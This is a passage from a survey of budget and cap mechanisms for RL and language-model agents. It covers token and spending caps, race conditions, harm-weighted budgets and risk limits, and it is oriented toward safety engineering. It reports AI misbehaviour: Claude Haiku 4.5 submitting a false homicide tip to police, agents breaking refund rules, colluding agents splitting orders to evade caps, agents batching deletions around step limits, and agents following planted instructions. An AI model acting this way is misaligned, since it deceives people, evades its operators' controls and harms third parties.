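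The ship test used about two years of tracking data from the Singapore Strait and the most crowded fifth of the scenarios. The agent steered one ship while the others repeated their recorded routes, and coming within 555 metres of another ship counted as a cost. The agent's rate of close encounters was 26%, compared with 30% for the human captains, and it reached its destination 88% of the time. Another method got the rate down to 11% but never reached the destination. The agent's improvement of four percentage points over the captains is only slightly larger than the three-point variation between training runs. The other ships also couldn't react to the agent as real ones would.

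*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea while the agent is still learning. The agent starts with a cautious policy that is already safe. The learned policy acts only while the cost so far, plus a pessimistic estimate of what the cautious policy would add, is below the budget. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over. With high probability, this keeps the expected cost within the budget in every training episode, but an episode's actual cost can still exceed it.

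### Turning the budget into a limit for each step

A simpler method divides the remaining budget equally among the remaining steps. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, applies it to simulated driving. If $R_t$ is the remaining budget and $T-t$ the number of steps left, an action may cost at most

$$\tau_t = g_t \, \frac{R_t}{T-t} ,$$

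where $g_t$ is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. The software replaces any action above this threshold with a safer one.

With a budget of 10 units and 100 steps, the first action may use up to 0.1. If the car has used only 2 units by halfway, the limit rises to $8/50 = 0.16$. An action that uses its full share leaves the same share for each later step, and one that uses less leaves more, so the budget part of the formula never tightens as long as every action stays within the limit. Tomashevskiy describes the threshold as tightening when costs build up, but only the traffic factor, or an action that uses more than the software predicted, can make the filter stricter.

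The total stays within the budget in every run if the software predicts each cost correctly and always has an action whose cost is below the threshold. The second condition fails on the robot's wet patch, where either action might cost a whole unit. The method suits costs that come in small amounts, such as driving a little too close to another car.

The cost in these tests measures that closeness, and collisions are reported separately. Across four driving tasks, each with four levels of change in traffic, the filter lowered the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. But the only comparison is with the same agent without a filter, so a fixed threshold might have done just as well. The tests also don't show how often the cost stayed within the budget. Although the filter is meant to prevent closeness, the minimum distance was smaller with it in 15 of the 16 settings. Tomashevskiy takes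 this as a sign that the filter intervenes selectively.

### Treating the allowance as free to spend

An agent with a damage budget has no reason to do less damage than the budget allows. In the left-or-right problem, the best policy under a limit of 5 does exactly 5 units of damage in every run, even if the designer hoped for fewer.

A larger allowance can therefore lead to much more damage. With one unit left on the wet patch, the robot must drive slowly, and it hits 0.05 shelves on average. With two units, it can try driving fast first and slow down if that fails, which takes six minutes on average instead of ten. If its reward depends only on speed, it will do this and hit 0.525 shelves on average, more than ten times as many.

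The designer can fix this by keeping the budget and adding a penalty for each collision. If the penalty is equivalent to nine minutes, slow driving becomes the better choice, and the budget still guarantees that collisions won't exceed the maximum.

Sometimes the designer wants the agent to use its budget. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to imitate a teacher that explores more widely when more of its budget remains. In their running tasks, once the teacher has encountered the hidden speed limit, it runs as fast as its budget allows.

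### Taking risks when the budget is nearly gone

Under the minimal-budget rule, the robot becomes more careful as its allowance shrinks, because it has fewer permitted actions. An agent can instead become less careful as its budget shrinks if running out only ends the process. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose budget is the reward they have accumulated. Gains refill the budget, and an agent that reaches zero has to stop. Any loss beyond the budget doesn't count against the agent, although its owner may have to bear it.

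In one of their games, an agent starts with \$1. Each round it can take a silver coin that always pays \$1, or flip a gold coin that wins or loses \$10 with equal probability. With three rounds left, choosing gold first leads to \$6.88 on average and silver first to \$6.50, so the agent should gamble. If it loses, it gives up only its \$1 and doesn't bear the other \$9 of the loss. With ten rounds left, silver is better, at \$11 compared with \$10, because an early loss would end a long series of safe gains. A low budget therefore encourages risk when few rounds remain and caution when many do.

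Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave the game to five language models from 2024 and 2025. The three reasoning models chose gold in the three-round game when told to think for as long as they needed, and silver when told to answer quickly. All five chose silver in the ten-round game. The test was informal, and the researchers don't present it as statistical evidence.

Making the bad outcome look worse doesn't stop the gambling, because the agent already ignores any loss beyond its budget. In this model, the designer has to make a safer action more rewarding instead, and this is guaranteed to work only if that action can't lead to the same bad outcome.

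A damage budget differs from this setting because gains don't refill it and it is meant to prevent the overrun. The same incentive can still appear if the designer enforces the budget by ending the episode at the first breach. An agent with one unit left then has no reason to prefer an action that does 2 units of damage to one that does 50, since both end the episode. The minimal-budget rule avoids this by blocking both actions.

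## Caps on calls and spending for language-model agents

A language model can act by calling tools. It writes a request to search a database, send an email or run code, and the program around it carries out the request. Every call costs money, and an agent stuck in a loop can make many calls, so engineers cap the number of calls, the spending, or the tokens (the word fragments that companies count when they bill for text). All of these are easier to count than damage, but many caps still fail, often because the exact price of a call is known only after it finishes.

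### Three places for a limit

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe a tool-using agent as a system with three parts: a model that reads and writes text, a tool runner that executes calls, and a runtime that connects them. The runtime finds the tool calls in the model's text, passes them to the tool runner, and adds the results to what the model reads next. Each tool call is an action in the sense used so far. The model can reach tools only through the runtime, so the runtime can refuse any call.

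A language-model agent uses some of its budget even when it does nothing. The model uses tokens to decide against acting, and in some tests the agent has to use a step to declare that it has finished. To avoid using any more of the budget, the program that runs the agent has to stop calling the model.

A designer can put a limit in three places:

| Where the limit is | What happens at the limit | Does it hold in every run? |
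|---|---|---|
| The instructions | The model may stop or carry on | No |
| The training reward | A trained model usually stops | No |
| The surrounding program | The program refuses the call | Yes, if it has an upper bound on the cost beforehand and keeps a correct balance |

### The budget as an instruction

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) tested how well models keep to a budget they are only told about. Most of their tests used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent does everyday digital tasks by writing code that calls simulated apps, such as a music or payment service. The instructions stated the budget and told the agent to stay strictly within it. After every turn, the agent saw how much remained.

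The experiments used two small models, Qwen3.5 with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Before further training, the larger model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half its runs. With a budget of 36 steps, it completed 37% of tasks within the budget, and the smaller model completed 19%. Some of those failures occurred because the tasks were hard.

Larger models break written rules too. Kamath and colleagues tested customer-service agents that had to follow rules about the order and content of their calls, such as identifying a customer before opening an order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 83.7%. When the program checked every call against a formal version of the rules and made the model try again after a violation, both reached 100% and completed slightly more tasks. Newer models may follow written rules more reliably than these two, which date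 from 2025, but compliance with an instruction still depends on the model.

### Training with a penalty or with a cutoff

Lamb and colleagues then trained both models with ten different rewards. The agent always saw its remaining budget, which is state augmentation again. The budget limited steps, calls to apps, or tokens. Separate runs used BabyAI, a small grid world described in text, with a budget of turns. With two models and four kinds of budget, there were eight experiments.

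Nine of the ten methods let the agent overspend during training, until it reached a fixed maximum of 40 or 50 turns. As with LICRA, only the reward discouraged overspending. Four of the methods show the main differences. The last column gives the gap to the best method's rate of success within budget, in percentage points, averaged over all budgets and experiments:

| Method | Task done within budget | Task failed within budget | Task done over budget | Task failed over budget | Average gap |
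|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trunc: stop the agent at the budget | 1 | 0 | impossible | impossible | 7.56 |
| Gate: no reward for overspending | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Gate-Neg: fixed penalty | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Dual: two adjustable penalties | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 2.92 |

Under both Trunc and Gate, a run earns 1 only if it finishes the task within the budget. Yet agents did worse when trained with Trunc, which stops a run when its budget runs out. Training compares eight runs of the same task with the same budget, then makes the actions in above-average runs more likely and those in below-average runs less likely. If one run in eight succeeds within budget, the average reward is 0.125, so the successful run is 0.875 above average and the others are 0.125 below. Under Gate, the agent also learns to avoid what it did after the budget ran out, which it can't learn under Trunc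 because the run has already stopped. It is less obvious why this would help an agent finish within its budget, and Lamb and colleagues don't isolate the cause.

If all eight runs overspend, Gate gives each of them zero and the agent learns nothing. Dual still scores them differently, because one of its penalties grows with the overrun. A run that uses 1.2 times its budget loses 0.1, and one that uses 1.8 times its budget loses 0.4. The other penalty is a Lagrange multiplier, which rises when more than 5% of runs overspend. Each budget has its own multiplier, so an agent can't make up for breaking tight budgets by keeping to generous ones.

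Lamb and colleagues capped this multiplier so that a success over budget never scores below a failure within budget. The penalty may therefore be too small to reduce over-budget runs to the 5% target, and even at that target one run in twenty would exceed the budget.

Gate-Neg generally kept agents within budget most often, but those agents completed fewer tasks, perhaps because they hesitated near the limit. No method kept every run within budget in every setting. Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs a cutoff when the agent is in use. Their results suggest combining a penalty in training, to teach the agent how to spend, with a cutoff during use, to enforce the maximum.

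The ranking is uncertain because most of the comparisons rest on one training run per method. Lamb and colleagues trained with another penalty three times, and the runs differed by about ten percentage points at some budgets. The gap between Trunc and Gate is only about four points, although it is an average over eight experiments, which makes it more reliable than a single result.

### More calls in each step

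The instructions recommended combining calls in a single step. Agents trained by the better methods did this more when they had fewer steps, making about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of ten steps and about 1.5 with a budget of 32. An agent trained only to complete tasks made about one call per step whatever its budget.

This saves steps, but the agent has fewer chances to check its work. In one training run, an agent with two steps left decided to "batch multiple delete calls in one step". It could delete as much as before, but without seeing the result of each deletion before starting the next. The garden's four valves and the insulin doses raised the same problem of what counts as one action. A designer worried about deletions has to count deletions, because a cap on steps gives the agent a reason to fit more deletions into each step.

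### Sixty-three overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents ran up unexpected costs. Khan searched GitHub bug reports from 21 popular projects for building or running agents, chosen because they had a budget setting or because someone had reported runaway costs. Of 167 candidates, Khan kept 110: the 63 confirmed cases, 28 in which the developers acknowledged a missing or broken limit, 14 requests for a limit, and 5 borderline reports. Because the search looked for failures, the catalogue shows that overruns recur in independent projects but not how common they are.

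Khan sorted all 110 entries by cause. The largest group, with 27 entries, was loops in which an agent kept retrying something that failed. In 22 entries, the software reported costs wrongly or not at all. Another 13 involved conversations that kept growing, 12 software with no working budget, and 11 agents that handed work to other agents. The rest involved stored data, images, and settings that the software silently ignored. These counts are rough, because a second person who sorted the same entries agreed only moderately with the first.

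One user reported the largest loss, about \$2,150. Another lost \$235 in four days to a coding agent that kept summarising its own conversation. In a third case, a component meant to observe the agent used up to 2 million tokens in one call. Developers often fixed such bugs within a day or two, after at least one user had lost money.

### A cap on calls doesn't cap the bill

Language models have no memory between calls, so the program usually sends the whole conversation again each time, and the provider charges for it again. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, work out how this adds up. If the first call sends $P$ tokens and every tool result adds $T$ more, then $N$ calls send

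$$N P + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\, T$$

tokens in total. With $P = 1{,}000$ and $T = 2{,}000$, ten calls send 100,000 tokens and twenty calls send 400,000. Doubling the number of calls quadruples the input. (Providers may charge less for repeated text, which makes the bill smaller.)

Khan tested whether existing limits could hold an agent to a two-cent spending cap when it kept retrying a failed task. The widely used frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen limited the agent to 20 steps, 5 iterations and 4 turns respectively. Two other tools tracked spending but checked it only after each call. All five exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, while a program that set money aside before each call never did.

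The step limits predictably failed to cap spending because they weren't designed to, but Khan found users relying on them for that. The 30 runs were almost identical because the model's settings removed most of the randomness, so they show how each mechanism works more than how often it fails. In 160 further runs with varying amounts of randomness, Khan's program again never exceeded its cap.

### Setting money aside before the call

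Suppose an agent has spent \$0.95 of its \$1.00 budget and the next call turns out to cost \$0.30. A program that checks only whether any money is left allows the call, and the total reaches \$1.25.

To prevent this, the program needs an upper bound $q$ on the cost before it makes the call. It refuses the call if $q$ is more than the balance. Otherwise it reserves $q$, makes the call, and returns the unused part to the balance. The proof for the garden's rain barrel then works with $q$ in place of the actual cost. To find $q$, the program can estimate the input's length before sending it and set a maximum length for the answer, which most providers accept.

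A cautious cost estimate leaves part of the budget unspent. In a live test with a cap of five cents and 40 small tasks, Khan's program completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents and refused the other 18. The average task cost about 0.18 cents, so the remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for five more. But the program reserved 5.64 times the actual cost, or about 1.04 cents per task, so it couldn't start another one.

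Reasoning models make the estimate much harder because they write long working notes before they answer, and the provider bills for these notes even when the customer can't see them. Khan puts the hidden notes at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer, so a 500-token answer may come with 2,500 to 25,000 hidden tokens. A program that reserved money for 1,000 tokens would let the agent go far over budget. The usual limit on answer length doesn't reliably cover the hidden notes, but providers offer separate settings that limit reasoning, and Khan recommends using those first.

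The balance also depends on the provider reporting usage correctly, and several bug reports describe missing or wrong figures. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions in which the provider reported only half of the real cost, and 666 of them went over the cap. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session went over, by an average of 138% of the cap. Comparing the balance with the real bill after every third call reduced that average overrun to about 23%.

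### Two agents and one balance

Suppose two agents share \$1.00. Each wants to make a call that the program expects to cost at most \$0.60 and that will actually cost \$0.55. If the program checks the balance before a call and subtracts the cost afterwards, both agents can pass the check before either has paid:

| Event | Check first, subtract later | Check and reserve together |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A asks to make its call | Balance \$1.00, allowed | \$0.60 reserved, \$0.40 left |
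| Agent B asks to make its call | Balance still \$1.00, allowed | Refused, because \$0.60 is more than \$0.40 |
| A's call finishes | \$0.45 left | \$0.05 returned, \$0.45 left |
| B's call finishes | \$0.10 over the cap | No call was made |

Programmers call this a race. Both checks were correct when the program made them, but the first was out of date by the time the second agent's call began. With $n$ agents, the total can exceed the cap by up to $(n-1)q$. This problem doesn't arise in the rain-barrel proof, which assumes one agent taking one action at a time, so nothing else can change the balance between the check and the payment.

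The program can prevent the race with a lock, which makes every other agent wait while it checks the balance and reserves the money. Alternatively, it can divide the budget among the agents before they start. Khan compared these methods with three agents at once. Each call had an estimated cost of 31 units and an actual cost of 23, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent:

| How the agents share the budget | Cap | Agents that ran | Total spent | Runs over the cap |
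|---|---|---|---|---|
| One balance, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| One balance with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Equal shares | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Equal shares | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

A second version of the lock, written in a different programming language, also stayed within the cap in all 30 runs.

The correct methods kept the total within 60 units partly by running fewer agents. Equal shares of 20 units were too small for any agent to start. With the lock, one agent ran and the program refused the other two. A second agent could have run if it had asked again later, since the first call left 37 units and the next needed only 31. The faulty version would appear safe with a cap of 69 or more, so a programmer who tests it with a generous budget may never notice the mistake.

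Khan's own tool is written in the programming language Rust, whose compiler can reject a program that copies a budget or spends it twice. The lock gives the same protection only if the programmer uses it everywhere.

### The effect on completed tasks

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, tested a fuller set of limits. Every call passes through a gateway, which allows at most 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 100 steps per task, and ends the task after 35 minutes. It also caps the length of each answer and the total number of tokens. The token budget $H$ always satisfies

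$$H = \text{used} + \text{reserved} + \text{unspent} .$$

A call only moves tokens from one of these accounts to another, and the gateway updates the accounts in a single step, so parallel calls can't use the same tokens twice. Total use never exceeds $H$ as long as no call bypasses the gateway or uses more tokens than it reserved. If a call uses more, the gateway ends the task, but only after the tokens have been used.

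An agent can't get more budget by restarting, because the gateway gives each part of a task its budget only once, even if the agent tries again under another name. The gateway keeps a tenth of the total budget for recovery, and the agent may use that reserve to resume interrupted work up to three times.

On 127 ordinary tasks, mostly customer service, the limits did little harm and hardly changed token use. Agents using one model completed 76% of the tasks with or without the limits, and agents using another completed 86% with them and 83% without.

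Chen and colleagues also ran attacks designed to inflate the agent's costs. In the case with the highest token use, the agent used 912,800 tokens without the token budget and about 211,000 with it, and its task completion rate was three percentage points lower with the budget. Both agents had the same limits on steps and time, so those limits alone didn't prevent a fourfold increase in token use. In another test, the budget lowered token use from 274,700 to 212,800, but the success rate fell from 57% to 43%.

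Agents completed more of their tasks when a recovery allowance gave interrupted tasks a limited second chance. Under the three kinds of attack, the completion rate rose from 21% to 58%, from 23% to 64% and from 31% to 55%.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar with a smaller set of 24 tasks. Under a fixed cap of ten cents, the agent completed 13. When the program raised the cap each time it could verify progress, the agent completed 22. A rising cap is a hard limit only if it has a final maximum.

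Such protection may still be rare. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,830 public repositories of code for tool servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, and found visible safeguards of this kind in 71. The search may miss limits in the programs that run the models, where Zhang and colleagues think they belong.

### A cheap call can do serious harm

The four studies of caps measured spending, the number of steps or tokens, and completed tasks. None compared how often agents did something harmful with and without a cap. The studies give good evidence that a well-built cap limits spending and the length of a run, but they don't show whether it makes harmful actions rarer.

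An agent can try to break a rule without exceeding any cap, as in a case described by Kamath and colleagues. A shop required refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. A customer who had paid by credit card asked for the money to go to a PayPal account, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send it there, although the rule was in its instructions. That takes one short call, well within every cap in this section. In tests with customers who tried to break the shop's rules, the same model acted harmfully more than 20% of the time, but never when the program checked the order and content of its calls.

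A cap can also cause harm by stopping an agent halfway through a task. If an agent moving a passenger to a later flight reaches its limit after cancelling the old booking but before making the new one, the passenger is left without a seat even though the agent stayed within budget. Starting again can also be risky, because a payment that seemed to fail may have gone through. Chen and colleagues' gateway therefore checks the actual state of an order before it lets an agent repeat any action.

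A cap shortens the time in which a misbehaving agent can act, but the agent can still send many wrong refunds in 400 tool calls. To limit those refunds directly, the program would have to count each call against the budget according to the harm it could do instead of the tokens it uses.

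## Limits that weigh actions by possible harm

A count limit treats a web search and a wrong refund as one action each, so it limits harm only if the designer knows the most harm one action can do. Some recent budgets instead weight each action by the harm it might cause. These budgets can limit losses across a large group of agents, but someone has to set each action's weight.

### From a number of actions to an amount of harm

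As in the garden, $k$ actions that each do at most $h$ harm do at most $kh$ in total, provided that doing nothing is harmless. If $x_t$ is the harm done at step $t$, then

$$\sum_t x_t \le k h, \qquad \text{and for } m \text{ agents with a cap of } k \text{ each, at most } m k h .$$

Suppose a purchasing agent may place three orders a day and can lose at most \$50,000 on each. It can then lose up to \$150,000 a day, and fifty such agents can lose up to \$7.5 million. If the company can afford to lose only \$250,000 a day, it can't allow even one order per agent, because fifty orders could lose \$2.5 million.

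The bound assumes that harms add up, but they don't always. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a private certificate, copies part of it into a note and later emails the note to an outsider. Reading the certificate does no harm by itself, and the email would be harmless if it contained something else. The bound still holds if $h$ is the most harm an action can do after any possible earlier actions. The email's $h$ then includes the harm of the whole leak, but the designer has to consider every history that could make the email harmful.

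### One form sent to the police

In July 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was having the model invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was about the murder and had a tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave no description.

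Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

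A cap on form submissions would not have prevented the false tip, because any useful cap allows at least one submission and the model needed only one. A cap for each test run would also allow one false tip in every run. Anthropic had relied on a list of forbidden actions: logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive. The list didn't rule out submitting forms.

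It is also hard to choose $h$ for such a form. The harm was small because the tip was marked as spam, but detectives could have spent days on it if it had reached them.

### A step limit based on the chance of harm

A designer who can't say how bad an event would be may still be able to estimate how likely it is. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) gives a formula for the largest number of steps that keeps the chance of the event within a tolerance. The formula is for a "scope escape", in which an action has an effect outside what the operator approved. The same calculation works for any harmful event that ends the run.

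Let $p$ be the chance of the event at each step. Let $q$ be the total chance that the run ends at that step, whether through this event, by finishing the task or by stopping safely. The run reaches step $t$ with probability $(1-q)^{t-1}$, so the chance that the event happens within $K$ steps is

$$F(K) = \sum_{t=1}^{K} p\,(1-q)^{t-1} = \frac{p}{q}\Bigl[1 - (1-q)^K\Bigr] .$$

Requiring $F(K) \le \varepsilon$ and solving for $K$ gives

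$$K_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1 - \varepsilon q / p)}{\ln(1-q)} \right\rfloor ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With $p = 0.001$, $q = 0.01$ and a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is $\ln 0.9 / \ln 0.99 \approx 10.5$, so the limit is 10 steps. The chance of harm is 0.96% after ten steps and 1.05% after eleven.

A run that ends for another reason can't do harm later, so even with no step limit, only $p/q$, or 10%, of these runs would end in harm. If the designer tolerates harm in 10% or more of runs, no step limit is needed and the formula no longer applies.

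The limit is much weaker for a group of agents. If fifty agents each take up to ten steps and their runs are independent, the chance that at least one does harm is $1 - (1 - 0.0096)^{50}$, or about 38%. Even with one step each, it is about 5%. Agents that use the same model or work in the same environment may not be independent. The chance for ten steps each could then be anywhere from 0.96% to 48%.

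The formula also assumes that $p$ and $q$ stay the same when the designer changes the limit. An agent may respond to a ten-step limit by taking shortcuts, like the agent in the previous section that combined several deletions in one step. Suppose a tight limit raises the chance of harm at each step from 0.001 to 0.003, while the chance of ending for other reasons stays at 0.009. The chance of harm within ten steps is then 2.8%, nearly three times the tolerance. Bouke therefore warns against using estimates from one budget to set another, unless the designer knows how behaviour changes with the budget.

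These estimates are also hard to obtain. Bouke checked 102 published safety evaluations of agents. None reported everything needed to estimate the chances, and 79 didn't distinguish running out of steps from failing at the task.

### Charging for what can't be undone

If the designer can put a separate bound $h(a)$ on the harm from each action $a$, the software can cap the sum of these bounds:

$$\sum_t x_t \;\le\; \sum_t h(a_t) \;\le\; B .$$

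This budget blocks any action whose bound on possible harm is more than the remaining balance, so the argument from the garden's rain barrel applies. It deducts possible harm in advance, whereas a damage budget falls only when damage occurs.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) applies this idea to groups of language-model agents. Its main example is a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each may place orders of up to \$50,000, with a separate limit on how often it can order. The company will accept at most \$250,000 in unrecoverable losses per trading day. In the example, a jump in a supplier's price gives every agent a good reason to buy at once.

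The software bases the charge for an order on the loss that would remain after cancellations, refunds and any other recovery. Nobody knows this loss in advance, so the software charges its 95th percentile, which is more than the actual loss 19 times out of 20. In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, and the charge is 52% of the value. An order for \$15,000 therefore uses \$7,800 of the budget, although the average loss is \$3,750.

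When an agent proposes an order, software outside the agent works out the type of action from the tool and the details of the request, so the agent can't lower the action's harm weight by calling a final purchase refundable. If the software doesn't recognise the action, it uses the highest weight of any type that might match. It then checks the remaining harm budgets of the agent, its workflow and the whole company. If all three have enough left, the software reserves the amount from each in a single step, as a well-built spending cap does. Otherwise it refuses the order.

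If every order is worth \$15,000, the company's budget covers 32 of them. Together they lose \$120,000 on average, or 48% of the loss the company will accept.

### What separate checks miss

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler compared this shared budget with separate checks on each agent's order size and frequency. The separate checks approved every purchase, yet the company exceeded its limit in all 300 simulated runs. Losses averaged 2.4 times the limit with 50 agents, 9.7 times with 200, and 48 times with 1,000. The shared budget kept average losses at about 0.48 times the limit for every group size.

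The largest number is partly a result of keeping the company's limit at \$250,000 as the group grew. The losses come to about \$12,000 per agent at each of these three sizes, so the total grows in proportion to the number of agents, which is the factor $m$ in the bound $mkh$. A company with 1,000 purchasing agents might accept a larger total loss, but the separate checks don't require anyone to decide on a total.

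The shared budget also limits agents that split an order to avoid a cap. When colluding agents divided a \$1.5 million transfer into small pieces, the separate checks let all of it through. The shared budget allowed \$459,000, however small the pieces were.

Stopping agents only after losses appeared worked less well. A circuit breaker stopped all agents once the observed loss reached the limit. The final loss was 1.03 times the limit when the circuit breaker detected losses instantly, and 2.2 times the limit when it detected them with a delay as long as the buying rush.

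The shared budget allowed all the routine orders placed before the rush but only 14% of the orders placed during it. Once the agents had used up the budget, even routine orders had to wait until the next period. Letting a person approve up to 50 extra actions per period restored 93% of the later activity and added \$75,000 of exposure. The simulation doesn't count approved exposure as a breach, so this option doesn't lower the total risk, but it makes someone responsible for the added exposure.

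### Wrong prices

The ledger guarantees only that the charges stay within the budget. Losses can still exceed it if the charges are too low, and Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested several ways this can happen:

| Problem with the charges | Runs in which losses exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Charges are half what they should be | 32% |
| A shared cause lowers recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
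| Colluding agents' final transfers count as refundable | 77% |

The third row shows the danger of charging for each order separately. An order can lose more than its charge. When orders are independent, those that lose less usually make up for it, but a shared cause can make most orders lose more than their charges at once. With recovery at 25%, the \$15,000 order loses \$11,250 on average but still uses only \$7,800 of the budget. Raising prices during the rush helped only if the software detected the problem almost immediately. When detection took a tenth of the rush, losses still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs.

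Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks to see whether agents react alike. In one of these, AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in the information an agent reads. When agents working on different tasks met the same planted instruction, on average 84% of them took the same kind of outside action. This supports the assumption about shared causes, although the company and its losses are simulated.

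### Budgeting expected harm

Counting an action's expected harm against a limit is less demanding than using a worst-case bound. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that decides how closely to check each tool call. It can run the call directly, verify it, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) or ask a person to approve it. The program calculates each call's expected harm by multiplying the estimated probability of an error by the harm the error would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a 20% chance of error, a search with a possible harm of 0.02 has an expected harm of 0.004, while an irreversible payment with a possible harm of 0.9 has an expected harm of 0.18.

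They also prove when a budget for expected harm works. Let $x_t$ be the harm from an action that the program runs directly, and $\bar r_t$ its charge. Suppose that, given what the program knows at the time, the expected harm of each such action is at most its charge, and that the charges never add up to more than $B$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t x_t\Bigr] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \bar r_t\Bigr] \;\le\; B .$$

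Expected values add up even when the actions depend on one another, so the proof doesn't need independence.

Like other limits on averages, a limit on expected harm allows single runs to go far over it. An action with a 5% chance of doing one unit of harm has an expected harm of 0.05, so it fits a budget of 0.08, but if the harm occurs, it is 12.5 times the budget.

In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the program counted its best estimate of the expected harm from each action it ran directly against the budget. The estimate was too low for 54% of these actions. This can happen even with well-calibrated estimates, which are right on average but too low some of the time. Harm from the actions run directly exceeded the budget of 0.08 by 2%, and a tighter budget of 0.04 by 10%. The budget also didn't cover actions that the program had checked first, and those actions caused about half of the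 remaining harm.

When both versions could use the same amount of computation for checks, adding the budget raised the share of runs with a seriously harmful error from 7.02% to 11.82%. Late in a run, the program had often used up the budget, so it spent its checks on low-risk actions, where they could prevent little harm. The version with the budget also asked for human approval half as often. When Zhang and colleagues compared the versions by the number of approvals instead, the budget neither helped nor hurt. These results depend on assumed effects, such as human approval preventing 96% of errors, so they may differ with real reviewers.

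### How harmless steps hide harm

A designer might instead limit the *harm rate*, which is the number of harmful actions divided by the number of all actions. Yu and colleagues prove that harm can still be likely under such a limit. Suppose every run has 100 actions, and in 30% of runs the last action leaks private data. The harm rate is 1% in those runs and zero in the others, so every run meets a 1% limit even though 30% of them leak data. For any rate limit $\alpha$, a run of at least $1/\alpha$ actions can include one harmful action without exceeding the limit. An agent could lower its harm rate by reading more files before the leak.

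The same thing happened in AgentDojo. When the harm rate was used to decide when to stop an agent, the rate stayed within its limit. But at three of the four reported settings, harm occurred in 13% to 23% of runs, as many as with no stopping rule.

Their alternative counts a run as harmful if any of five listed kinds of harm occurs before the program stops it. The program gives every proposed call a risk score and stops the run before the first call above a threshold. To choose the threshold, it replays $n$ recorded runs and picks the highest value for which

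$$\frac{1 + \text{number of harmful runs}}{n + 1} \le \alpha .$$

A 5% limit allows at most 23 harmful runs among 492 recorded ones. Yu and colleagues prove that the chance of harm in a new run is then at most 5%, averaged over the possible sets of recorded runs. The guarantee holds only if new runs come from the same conditions as the recorded ones, and it covers only the kinds of harm on the list.

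The method kept average harm within the reported limits on AgentDojo, although nobody had independently checked the harm labels. It also stopped almost every run when the limit was strict, especially with one of the two language models tested.

### Who sets the price?

Each of these methods requires someone to decide what counts as harm, and usually how much each kind matters. This problem is older than language-model agents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room. The designer can penalise breaking the vase but, as with the neighbour's cellar in the garden example, can't list everything else the robot might damage. The paper therefore suggests penalising "change to the environment" in general, or giving the agent an impact budget.

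A robot's impact on a room is hard to define. If impact means any difference from how the room was at the start, the robot also has a reason to stop people from moving things. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot did nothing. But doing nothing can itself have effects, for example when the robot is already carrying a heavy box. The measure also depends on how the designer describes the world. A spinning fan might count as constant or as always changing.

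Amodei and colleagues also consider measuring an agent's influence by how much information its actions can pass to the world. An agent that can only press or not press a button has at most one bit of influence, even if the button cuts off power to a million homes. Like a count limit, this measure does not depend on what the button does.

The irreversibility budget assigns a harm score to particular kinds of action, so it doesn't need a general definition of impact. This works best when the harm is an amount of money, as with a purchase order. A false murder tip or a leaked medical record has no obvious score. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest separate budgets for harms that have no common unit, such as lost money and lost data, but someone still has to set each budget.

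They also recommend setting prices too high rather than too low. If prices are too low, losses can exceed the limit without anyone noticing, whereas high prices cause refusals that staff can see and correct. But at four times the correct price, agents could carry out only 5% of the purchases they proposed, measured by value.

The company can also improve its prices by comparing them with its actual losses, but this works poorly for rare disasters because it has few or no examples to learn from. It might need a lot of data, since under Yu and colleagues' formula a designer would need at least 999,999 recorded runs, none of them harmful, to certify a one-in-a-million chance of harm.

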